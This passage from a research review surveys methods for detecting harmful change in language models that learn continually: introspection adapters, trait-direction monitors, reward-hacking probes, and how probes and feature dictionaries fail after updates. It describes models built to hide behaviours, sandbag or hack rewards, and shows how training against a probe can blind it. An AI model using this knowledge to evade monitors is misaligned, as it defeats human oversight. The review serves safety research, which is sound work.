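*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended DIT to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and to more varied changes. The main adapter learned from about 600 models in six categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play and quirks that appeared in only a small part of the training data. Early versions often invented behaviours, so the researchers added a second training stage that taught the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

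The adapter worked on kinds of models it was not trained on. In a test on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and extra training not to reveal them, an automated investigator made ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals.

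Shenoy and colleagues also built nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, like those in the disguised-data experiments described earlier. With five guesses per model, the adapter revealed the problem in 57.8% of attempts. Its reports described the model's failure to refuse harmful requests but did not mention the cipher. A probe can't detect anything until someone supplies a message in the right cipher, whereas the adapter needed only general questions.

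The adapter did less well on a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward system. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of 52 such habits, up from 2 without the adapter, but it never reported their common purpose, which was to score well with the reward system.

The main obstacle to routine use is false alarms. The adapter tends to make a model claim some of the behaviours from the adapter's training even when the model has none of them. In a test on sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose, two models that really did sandbag reported it in 33.0% of their answers, but other models with hidden behaviours also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. Training on more harmless models might reduce false alarms, but in a separate comparison, including a category of harmless role-play lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%.

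The developer of a model that keeps changing would also have to choose when to retrain the adapter. Models correctly reported two test behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when they acquired the behaviour after the adapter was trained, but 8% and 10% of the time when the starting model already had it. Training a new adapter on each month's model could therefore make harmful behaviour learned the month before harder to find. Training an adapter also takes a lot of work, because it requires hundreds of specially made models, but applying a finished one takes little.

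### Side effects that nobody trained for

In the experiments on DIT and introspection adapters, somebody had chosen a behaviour and trained it into the model. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied a case closer to everyday learning in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026). They took 213 adapters that people had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, often for purposes unrelated to safety. The researchers ran each adapted model on 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud or cyberattacks, and compared its answers with the original model's. They then trained introspection adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

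They also designed a new type of introspection adapter. The usual type adds its own output to that of the fine-tuned model. The new one receives the original model's output and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs, so it can work on the change directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on models that were not part of the training:

| Category of harm | Starting model | Always giving the most common answer | Probe | Usual adapter | New adapter |
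|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | Qwen3-14B | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| In the training data | Gemma3-12B | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| New | Qwen3-14B | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| New | Gemma3-12B | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

At best, the new adapter was about 8 percentage points more accurate than always giving the most common answer. On Gemma with new categories, the gain was less than one point. The usual adapter scored higher on Gemma under a measure that gives equal weight to "safer", "riskier" and "unchanged" (36.7 to 26.3 for new categories). This suggests that part of the new adapter's accuracy came from choosing the most common answer more often. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were available for these tests, so small differences may be due to chance.

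The adapters did better on new categories when their training had included the same model, but this helps little in online learning, where each update produces a new model. The adapters can also write a longer report on how the behaviour has changed, and Yoshida and colleagues found these reports clearly better than what the fine-tuned models wrote without help. They present the method as a first check that takes little compute, to be run before full safety tests. For now, a developer who can run the 1,523 prompts after each update would learn more from them than from the adapters.

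### Differences as small as one update

Nobody appears to have tried these tools on the weight difference from a single update. The earliest WeightWatch checkpoints came after 100 steps. The hidden-topic models for DIT each learned from 270 examples, and the news models from 100 stories. The models for the introspection adapters learned from about 500 to 10,000 examples in the categories for which Shenoy and colleagues give sizes, and the Hugging Face adapters were already fully trained. Nearly all the models built for DIT and introspection adapters had also been taught just one or a few clear lessons, whereas a batch of live data contains thousands of unrelated ones.

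A single update is hard to interpret because much of it depends on which examples happened to be in the batch. A harmful push is easier to detect in the sum of many updates, as with running totals of gradient scores. If each update has a cosine of only 0.001 with a harmful direction and is otherwise random, the total after 10,000 updates has a cosine of about 0.1. A researcher who helped develop contrastive weight vectors did an informal check by training a small model on the same batch for several steps. The resulting changes resembled each other far more than chance would explain, but less than the researcher had expected, who suspected that changes from one step or one example might be too noisy.

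Multiplying a small difference by 50, for example, and adding it to a spare copy of the weights might make its effect easier to detect. But this would also magnify the noise, and it relies on the model responding to a large change as it does to a small one. That was not true in Xu's experiments once the change reached 5% of the weights' size.

Composer's updates may be large enough to avoid some of these difficulties, since each one combines hours of use. But Cursor changes all the model's weights, and most of the tools that describe updates in words were trained on LoRA adapters. Yoshida and colleagues' new adapter needs the fine-tuning change as a separate component, which full training doesn't provide. When Goel and colleagues applied DIT to models with changes to all their weights, it still worked well on Gemma but noticeably worse on Qwen. WeightWatch isn't restricted to LoRA adapters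 and would be the easiest of these tools to try on a system like Composer.

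## Do internal measurements show harm before behavioural tests do?

An internal measurement can be accurate but come too late to help. To find out whether it gives early warning, researchers have to track a model through training and record when the measurement and the behaviour each first cross a threshold for harm. The most direct study found that both usually crossed at the same checkpoint. The studies in this section all used ordinary fine-tuning or experimental reinforcement learning, not learning in deployment.

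### What makes a comparison fair?

A monitor of this kind runs a fixed set of prompts through the model before training and again at each checkpoint, and compares the average activations. For the behavioural test, the model answers a separate set of questions and a judge, usually another language model, counts the bad answers. The monitor's lead is then:

lead = (step at which the behavioural test first crosses its threshold) − (step at which the monitor first crosses its own)

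To compare how early they detect harm, internal measurements and behavioural tests have to use the same checkpoints. If the overseer reads the activations every 10 steps but tests behaviour only every 50, the activations can seem to reveal harm 40 steps earlier just because nobody tested behaviour in between.

The behavioural test also needs enough answers. If 2% of a model's answers are bad, a test of 50 answers has a 36% chance of containing none, while a test of 1,000 will contain about 20. An internal monitor may therefore detect harm before the smaller test only because that test sampled too few answers.

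The thresholds need to be set before the experiment, because someone who chose them after seeing the results could make the alarm look early or late. Suppose the share of bad answers starts at zero and rises by one percentage point every 10 steps, and the monitor raises its alarm at step 50. The alarm comes 10 steps early if 6% counts as dangerous, but 10 steps late if 4% does.

### Tracking seven traits

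Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) came close to meeting these conditions in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. They used the model's activations from before fine-tuning to compute one direction per trait, much like a persona vector.

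Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. They projected the change in this average since the start of training onto each trait direction, which gave seven numbers per checkpoint.

The monitor uses these numbers to estimate how often the model will give misaligned answers. It does this with a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest must be trained on data from earlier training runs in which the researchers also measured the behaviour.

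For those earlier runs, the team trained four open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with a few harmful requests, and harmless maths problems. They then tested the monitor on runs with three other datasets, which contained risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with bad associations. Each run trained a LoRA adapter on 1,000 examples. They repeated each combination of model and dataset three times, which gave 36 test runs and 468 checkpoints.

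The behavioural test consisted of 72 questions with one answer each, and GPT-4o was the judge. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned, a threshold the team had chosen from the earlier runs. By this standard, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them and flagged five of the 251 safe ones, for an AUROC of 0.989. The table compares it with other signals from the same runs:

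| Signal in Nghiem and colleagues | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the adapter's weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The choice of traits affected how many dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed. It missed 36.9% when the team replaced the traits with seven directions unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% with random directions.

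The method for turning the seven numbers into an estimate also mattered. Another method based on decision trees missed 2.3% of harmful checkpoints and flagged 11.6% of safe ones, while a simple weighted sum missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%. The earlier runs gave no clear reason to prefer the random forest to the other tree-based method, so the random forest's false positive rate is probably somewhat too low.

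### Did the alarm come early?

Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. The monitor's alarm came before the behavioural test crossed 6% in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero and the average was 0.4 steps. The earliest alarm came 20 steps ahead and the latest were 10 steps behind. All four early alarms came in runs that trained Llama or Qwen models on risky financial advice. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is useful mainly as a way to screen checkpoints with little compute.

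The five false positives seem less serious because they all came from runs that later became dangerous. The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

The monitor gave no advance warning partly because of how it was designed. The researchers trained it to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so even a perfect monitor's estimate would have crossed 6% exactly when the actual rate did. Training it to estimate the rate 20 or 30 steps later might have given advance warning, and the published result doesn't rule this out.

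There was also little time for internal measurements to give an early warning. The 24 dangerous runs contained 217 dangerous checkpoints, an average of about nine out of 13 per run. A typical run therefore became dangerous around step 40, and the first measurement after training began was at step 10.

The behavioural test had too few answers to show exactly when the misalignment rate passed 6%. At least five of the 72 answers had to be misaligned to exceed that threshold. A model that gives misaligned answers 9% of the time has about a one in five chance of giving four or fewer, which would make it look safe at that checkpoint. A lead or delay of one checkpoint could therefore easily be due to chance. With ten times as many answers, the same model would almost never score 6% or lower.

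The monitor could still provide earlier warnings, even if the activations don't change before the behaviour does, because it takes less computation and can therefore be run more often. It processes only 115 prompts, whereas the behavioural test has to generate 72 answers of up to 600 tokens and send each to the judge twice. If a developer ran the monitor every 10 steps and the behavioural test every 100, the monitor might detect harm up to 90 steps sooner.

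### What the monitor had to know beforehand

A monitor that reacts to any training would be useless on a model that is always learning. To test for this, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless stories about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then trained each model on either the reckless or the careful answers. The careful training also moved the activations a long way, in Llama 72% as far as the reckless training did. But the monitor distinguished the two fairly well, missing six of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagging two of 216 safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints.

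The monitor could do this because it had been trained on runs in which a model became dangerous. A version trained without the three datasets of harmful advice, but with the sports stories, missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When the sports stories were also left out, it missed 68%. For three of the four models, the remaining runs contained at most three dangerous checkpoints to train on. A developer would therefore have to deliberately train several models to misbehave before the monitor could work, and it might still miss harm from live data that differed too much from those examples.

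How well the monitor works also depends on how the model is trained. The monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints in runs that changed all the weights, as Composer's updates do. Activations kept changing for about 60 steps when training used adapters, but settled within 10 with full training. The monitor also never raised an alarm when training started from an already misaligned model, because it measures change from the starting point. It would need a trustworthy starting model, which a system that has been learning for months may no longer have.

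### When behavioural tests are early enough

Internal measurements are less useful if ordinary tests already find the problem in time. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in runs of about 40 steps, and tested their behaviour about every five steps. The test had 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the model would do after a betrayal. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on secure code.

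Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both repetitions, and both had more than 200 billion weights. There were seven cases when models that became misaligned in one repetition were also counted. At the last checkpoint before each model became measurably worse than its twin, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, and never less than 75%. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, broad misalignment appeared only after step 8, when the model had learned 93% of what it would learn about the task. A developer who tested every five steps and went back one checkpoint after a bad result would lose only what the model learned from 640 examples.

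However, the task itself was to write insecure code. If the developer didn't want that either, the model had learned something harmful well before the broader misbehaviour appeared. A behavioural test for insecure code would have shown this, but only if someone had thought to include one. The 93% figure measures how much of the intended task performance is kept when training stops early, not how much harm is avoided.

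The result also depends on the content of the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. At no point in training had a model learned 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. They think this is because medical advice is much closer to the topics in their test, such as harm to people. Truthfulness also declined early in two of the code runs, where scores on a standard test of common misconceptions fell when the models had learned 5.9% and 0% of the task.

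This may help explain why Nghiem and colleagues found that internal measurements gave so little advance warning. Their dangerous test runs all used financial or professional advice, which probably causes early misbehaviour in the same way. Training a very large model on insecure code would leave more time for an early warning, but the largest models they tested had 14 billion weights.

Stopping early is also harder to apply to live learning, because the model never finishes learning from a stream of user data the way it finishes learning a fine-tuning task. Schreiber and Goldstein needed the twin to separate the effect of the insecure code from the general effects of fine-tuning. A developer with live data has no harmless version of the same conversations to train a twin on. The developer could compare the model with its old checkpoint instead, but then every harmless side effect of learning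 would count as a difference.

They also use a rather generous definition of a safe checkpoint: 720 completions showed no statistically significant difference. A small difference could still exist, so a larger test or an internal measurement might have placed some of the starting points earlier.

### Internal signals that did not match the behaviour

Some researchers hoped for a simpler signal than a set of trait directions. In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported that an adapter's weights changed direction sharply as a model became misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this change in Qwen2.5-14B while repeatedly making the model worse and better again. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order (safe, risky, safe).

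To measure a turn at step t, they compared the adapter's weights v with the weights five steps before and five steps after:

turn(t) = cos( v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t) )

The result is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the weights go back the way they came. The formula uses the weights from five steps later, so an overseer can't use it to detect a turn as it happens.

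The measure rose sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but there was no matching change in the rate of misaligned answers. In later phases the measure rose and fell many times, whether the model was getting worse or better. The overall size of the gradient was no more informative. It was usually smaller during training on safe advice, with one jump around step 200. Rao and colleagues conclude that neither signal reliably coincides with a change in behaviour.

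They tested only one model, mostly on one dataset, and compared the curves without reporting a statistical test. But the result agrees with the table above, in which the size of the adapter's weight change failed to flag half of the dangerous checkpoints. Measures of how far or how sharply the weights move are poor indicators of harm. The trait directions probably did better because they relate the movement to a meaningful trait.

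In Rao and colleagues' experiments, 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed to remove the model's misalignment almost completely, and further training on risky advice could not bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again. A monitor trained on the original data might have learned to recognise long answers instead of safe ones, so anyone who builds one should check the data for such differences before training it.

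### The date of onset depends on the score

The moment at which a model "becomes misaligned" depends on which behaviours the test covers. The eight separate scores in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which cover deception, discrimination and sycophancy among others, show how much this matters. For each behaviour, the benchmark compares the rate after training, r′, with the rate before, r:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

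If the share of test items on which a model deceives rises from 50% to 60%, the shift is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A shift of 1 would mean that the model deceives on every item.

Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the usual eight questions about wishes, boredom and similar subjects, but an average shift of 0.18 for discrimination. Models trained on a set of flawed maths answers also scored 0.00 on the eight questions, but had a shift of 0.31 for deception. If an internal monitor had flagged harm during this training, researchers using the eight questions would have called it a false positive, while researchers using a test for deception might have called it correct, or even late.

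Across the benchmark's 104 fine-tuned models, the single rate correlated with the average shift at 0.84, so it reflects fairly well how much a model has changed overall. But in 68% of 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Nghiem and colleagues checked their scoring with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a separate test of 140 prompts. The second judge agreed with GPT-4o about which of the 36 finished models were dangerous, and the test agreed with the monitor on 96.4% of checkpoints. These checks make it unlikely that the detection figures depend on which judge was used. But the second judge assessed only the final checkpoints, so it could not confirm when each run became dangerous. Settling the timing would require scoring each behaviour separately at every checkpoint. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* did not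 do this, since it scored only finished models, each trained once per dataset.

The benchmark also suggests that results from older models may not hold for newer ones. The two most recent models it covers changed least, with average shifts of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. In the Qwen model, the adapters left parts of most layers unchanged, which may explain the tiny shift. Nobody knows yet whether such models are harder to corrupt in general or only with this way of training.

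### Signs of reward hacking

During reinforcement learning, the training program can check the model's activations for reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in the scoring) while the model writes a reply, and act before the reward changes any weights. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies this in tasks with a deliberate loophole. Its probe is trained on examples of reward hacking from other settings, with a threshold that flags 5% of harmless validation cases. The paper compares the probe with a language model that judges the same behaviour using a general description of reward hacking but isn't told about the loophole. It also simulates monitors that are right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, which can show how accurate a monitor has to be to help.

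This is a fair way to compare internal and external monitors, but a probe that detects a hack in a reply is detecting behaviour that has already happened. The probe gives early warning only if it catches the first few hacks, before the rewards make them common.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) looks for signs of hacking while the model is still writing. The researchers train the monitor using one adapter trained only on examples of reward hacking and another trained on none, then test it on adapters whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% such examples. The 5% case most resembles a live stream of training data, where most of the data would be harmless. However, all these adapters were fine-tuned on written examples rather than trained with reinforcement learning. A warning halfway through a reply could be used to stop that reply,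 but not to predict whether the next update will make hacking more likely.

A sign that appears before the model starts to cheat would be more useful. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that represents the sense that a task is going badly, and links it to reward hacking. The projection onto this direction rose when the prompt reported more failed attempts, but not when it reported a longer running time. The projection therefore reflects the model's current situation more than what it has learned in training. To use it as a warning about updates, an overseer could give every checkpoint the same list of failures and measure whether the projection rises more in later checkpoints. This would be a new experiment, and it might not reveal any warning sign.

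### Detecting that something has changed

All these monitors work only if someone has specified the harm in advance. Developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training, offers a more general warning. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed looking for phase transitions, in which a model abruptly acquires a new internal structure, such as the pattern-completing mechanism that Olsson and colleagues found. Ideally, a developer who detected a dangerous transition could stop the training.

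One of the main tools is the local learning coefficient, written λ (lambda). Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, explains it as a measure of how much room there is around a good solution. Start from weights with a low loss and count the nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks too:

volume ≈ c·ε^λ

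If a model has one weight w and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε. The width of that range is 2·ε^(1/2), and λ is the exponent of ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the width is 2·ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the weight doesn't have to be set as precisely in the second case. In a large model, a low λ means that many directions in weight space hardly affect the loss, and researchers treat such a solution as simpler.

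In the theory, a learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately:

n·(loss) + λ·log n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 20. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 135 and 188, so the learner ends up with the simple solution. With 3,000, they are about 340 and 310, so it switches to the complex one. This switch is a phase transition, in which λ jumps from 5 to 20. But the theory describes an idealised learner, and Hoogland acknowledges a gap between it and how people train real networks.

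An overseer could estimate λ at every checkpoint and look for sudden changes. A little evidence suggests that this might give an early warning. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, commented that training and test performance lag behind phase transitions, and that λ seemed to reveal a transition sooner in a very small model. He did not know whether it would do so early enough to catch a structure as it began to form. He was comparing λ with general performance, not with a test for harmful behaviour.

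The method would also miss anything a model learns gradually. Hoogland and colleagues list this as one way their programme could fail. Another is that transitions could be too frequent for anyone to investigate them all. The method might miss emergent misalignment, since the bad answers in Evans's runs became more common gradually.

An overseer could not tell from even a reliable jump in λ whether the change was harmful, because λ is calculated only from the loss and the weights. In the example with w², λ is 1/2 whether w controls French grammar or a willingness to deceive. Harmful learning might even lower λ, if general malice is a simpler solution than malice confined to code. Hoogland and colleagues suggest a more modest use for detected changes, which is to help evaluators decide when to test the model and which weights to examine.

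How much work this would save depends on how often harmless learning triggers the alarm. Nghiem and colleagues did not measure λ, but they tested an alarm based only on how far the activations had moved along the main direction of change. It flagged about 69% of checkpoints in longer runs on ordinary instructions, where the models stayed safe throughout. When the alarm also accounted for the number of training steps, its false positive rate fell to between 0% and 2.8%, depending on the model, and it still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

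## Do the measuring tools still work after the model has changed?

Researchers build probes, persona vectors and sparse autoencoders from the activations of one checkpoint. Once the weights change, the same text produces different activations, and a tool that was accurate before the change can give wrong readings. In its essay proposing to split gradients into labelled features, Goodfire calls this perhaps the most challenging problem for its plans. So far researchers have studied the problem in fine-tuning, preference training and experimental reinforcement learning, but not in models that learn in deployment.

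### What an update can do to a probe

A linear probe computes a score, w·h + b, from an activation h and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. An update changes h but leaves w, b and the threshold as they were. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the probe reads the first and flags anything above 0.5. The table shows typical activations after different kinds of update:

| What the update does | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | What still works |
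|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | The old probe |
| Shifts every activation | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | The old probe with a new threshold |
| Moves the concept's direction | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | A new linear probe |
| Mixes the concept with another feature | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | A nonlinear probe, such as one that multiplies the two numbers |
| Removes the information | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No probe at this layer |

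In the fourth row, harmful and harmless texts have the same average, so no weighted sum can separate them, although the information is still there. Any of these changes can happen by accident as the model learns something else. They are more likely to matter when training favours low scores on the probe.

### Ageing through ordinary updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) kept safety probes fixed while the models changed. It covered two models, four kinds of monitor, 12 types of update, six layers and five random seeds, which gave 2,520 usable comparisons. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, hardly affected the probes. Fine-tuning did more damage, which depended strongly on what the probe measured. Probes for private information had a large drop in 57.1% of comparisons.

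*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast after a little training to refuse harmful requests, though on Qwen2.5-7B the average drop was only 0.1 to 1.2 points. The paper also tests a way to slow the ageing. The probe receives a list of similarities between an activation and those of some fixed reference texts, instead of the raw activation. These similarities stay the same if an update rotates all activations together. This method substantially reduced the ageing in the adapter updates the paper tried. It would probably help less if an update changed only how the model represents harmful requests.

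AUROC may not reveal part of the problem, because it measures how well a probe ranks texts and doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose harmless texts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold flags 5% of harmless texts. If an update shifts every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same. But raising every score by 1 increases the false positive rate to 26%, and lowering every score by 1 reduces the share of harmful texts the probe catches from 91% to 64%.

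According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), safety fine-tuning disturbs fixed thresholds more than the same amount of general fine-tuning. The Aether researchers suggest adding a little character training before each redeployment, but that training could disrupt the probes just before release. The paper also cites Das and Fioretto, who advise developers to retrain probes after fine-tuning and recalibrate them after model updates. However, on the pair of models that Das and Fioretto used, the old threshold's false positive rate stayed within a factor of two.

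Some fixed tools still work reasonably well after a model changes. Nghiem and colleagues took seven trait directions from the models before fine-tuning, and these still worked at later checkpoints. But the fine-tuning runs lasted little more than a hundred steps, so they don't show how well the directions would work after months of learning.

### Do feature dictionaries survive fine-tuning?

A sparse autoencoder can become unreliable in two ways after the model changes. Its features may no longer add up to the model's activations, or they may still add up correctly but have labels that have become misleading. Researchers usually check for the first problem, which is easier to measure.

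*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested autoencoders trained on base models, which only continue text, on versions of those models fine-tuned for conversation. This usually worked, but it failed on the first version of Gemma 2B. For Mistral-7B, the team also refitted the old autoencoder on 5 million activations from the chat model. The result was about as good as a new autoencoder trained on 800 million tokens, 160 times as much data.

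*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The old autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7% to 9% less well, but the active features often changed. On the tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

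This matters for safety because the features connected with refusal changed too. In Gemma-2-2B, the team listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in the base model and in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. The team used the chat model's list to build an approximate refusal direction, and removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%. Removing the direction built from the base model's list left about 70% safe. An overseer who kept monitoring the base model's features would have missed most of the relevant ones in the chat model. Some of the difference may come from the prompt format, because the base model had no chat template. The team also studied refusal in only one model.

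Both studies compare one version of a model with the next. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, followed a longer series, in which each of five generations trained only on text written by the one before. A second series started from the same model and trained for as long on text from outside sources. The researchers measured how much worse an autoencoder did on the first series than on the second:

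damage = (quality on the model trained on outside text) − (quality on the model trained on its own text)

The original autoencoder became steadily worse on the self-trained models. In Gemma-2-2B, the damage was small in an early layer and large in a late one, where researchers expect to find more abstract concepts. Refitting the autoencoder to each generation removed most of the reconstruction damage, but in the much smaller Pythia-160M, individual features remained less useful. A probe limited to the best one or few features still did worse than before, while a probe that used all of them did about as well as before.

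Suppose an activation of (1, 0) means "insecure code" and (0, 1) means "politeness". A refitted dictionary might use two directions rotated by 45 degrees from these. It would reconstruct the first activation exactly, as a sum of the two new features with weights of about 0.7 and −0.7, but the label "insecure code" would no longer fit either feature. An overseer therefore can't assume that the old labels still apply because the reconstruction is good.

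The experiment was harsher than most live learning would be. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times that of the comparison model. Gupte and colleagues ran each series only once, and Gemma showed no lasting loss of useful features after refitting. Their measure also subtracts any deterioration that ordinary training causes, so it is of little use for judging a model that learns mainly from its users' text.

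Nghiem and colleagues also trained their sparse autoencoder before fine-tuning the model, and it did badly at later checkpoints. But it had only 256 features and was trained for a few seconds, so changes in the model may not have been the main cause.

### When training uses the monitor's score

Developers may be tempted to use a good probe for training as well as for monitoring. If it detects harmful replies, they can penalise the model for every reply with a high score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied what this does to the probe. The researchers, most of them at Goodfire, separate two effects of such a penalty. If z is the probe's score for a reply and the penalty equals z, the gradient of the average penalty is:

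average of [z · ∇log P(reply)] + average of [∇z]

Training on the first term makes high-scoring replies less likely. Training on the second lowers a reply's score without changing its words, because the model can learn to represent the same reply differently. A developer can keep the first term and drop the second by treating the score as an ordinary reward, with no gradient passing through the probe.

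In one set of experiments, the team trained Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B without its refusal behaviour to give fewer harmful answers. In another, Qwen3.5-9B solved number puzzles and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. The table gives AUROC for the harmful answers and balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is also chance, for the puzzles:

| Training in Fel and colleagues | Original probe before | Original probe after | New linear probe |
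|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, gradient through the probe, 50 updates | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Harmful answers, gradient through the probe, 400 updates (Mistral) | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Forbidden file, gradient through the probe, 150 updates | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Forbidden file, no gradient through the probe, 150 updates | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.98 |

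After 400 updates, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, which is worse than chance, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. An overseer who relied on it would have thought the model was improving whether or not it was. A new linear probe could still use the activations to distinguish harmful answers from safe ones. In the harmfulness experiments where the team used the probe's score only as a reward, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. The harmfulness results come from one run per setting, while those for the forbidden file average three runs.

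A probe can still work after the difference between average harmful and average safe activations changes direction. In one Mistral run, this difference rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. Suppose the difference was (1, 0) and becomes (1, 1.2). It has rotated by 50 degrees, but a probe that uses only the first number still measures a gap of 1. An overseer who discarded probes whenever the direction rotated would lose some that still worked, so it is better to test them on labelled examples.

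The team found clearer cases of hidden and lost information in an image model that classified birds. They tried to stop it from relying on the background. After one method erased linearly readable information about the background at a middle layer, the original probe's score fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. With a different penalty at the last layer, even a new nonlinear probe failed, so the model had probably stopped representing the background there. In the language models, a nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a new linear probe's.

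Training can also favour low probe scores when the probe isn't part of the loss or the reward. Fel and colleagues mention developers who adjust rewards or training settings after they notice cheating. Discarding every update that a monitor flags has a similar effect. Suppose 10% of proposed updates are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. About 1.2% of the accepted updates are then harmful. Discarding the flagged updates is still worthwhile, but the same monitor can't reveal the remaining harmful ones, because they are all of a kind that it misses. A capable model might also influence its own updates.

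### Refitting the probe during training

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used a probe as the only training signal for better behaviour and let gradients pass through it. Their main comparison was between a fixed probe and one they refitted after every update. They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers and trained the model for 50 steps.

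With a fixed probe, the training loss fell to zero while the models' harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) stayed above 0.40. Harmful and harmless activations had moved together across the probe's boundary, as in the second row of the first table. Refitting the probe prevented this, and harmful answers became much less common. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score on a test that pressures a model to lie rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe.

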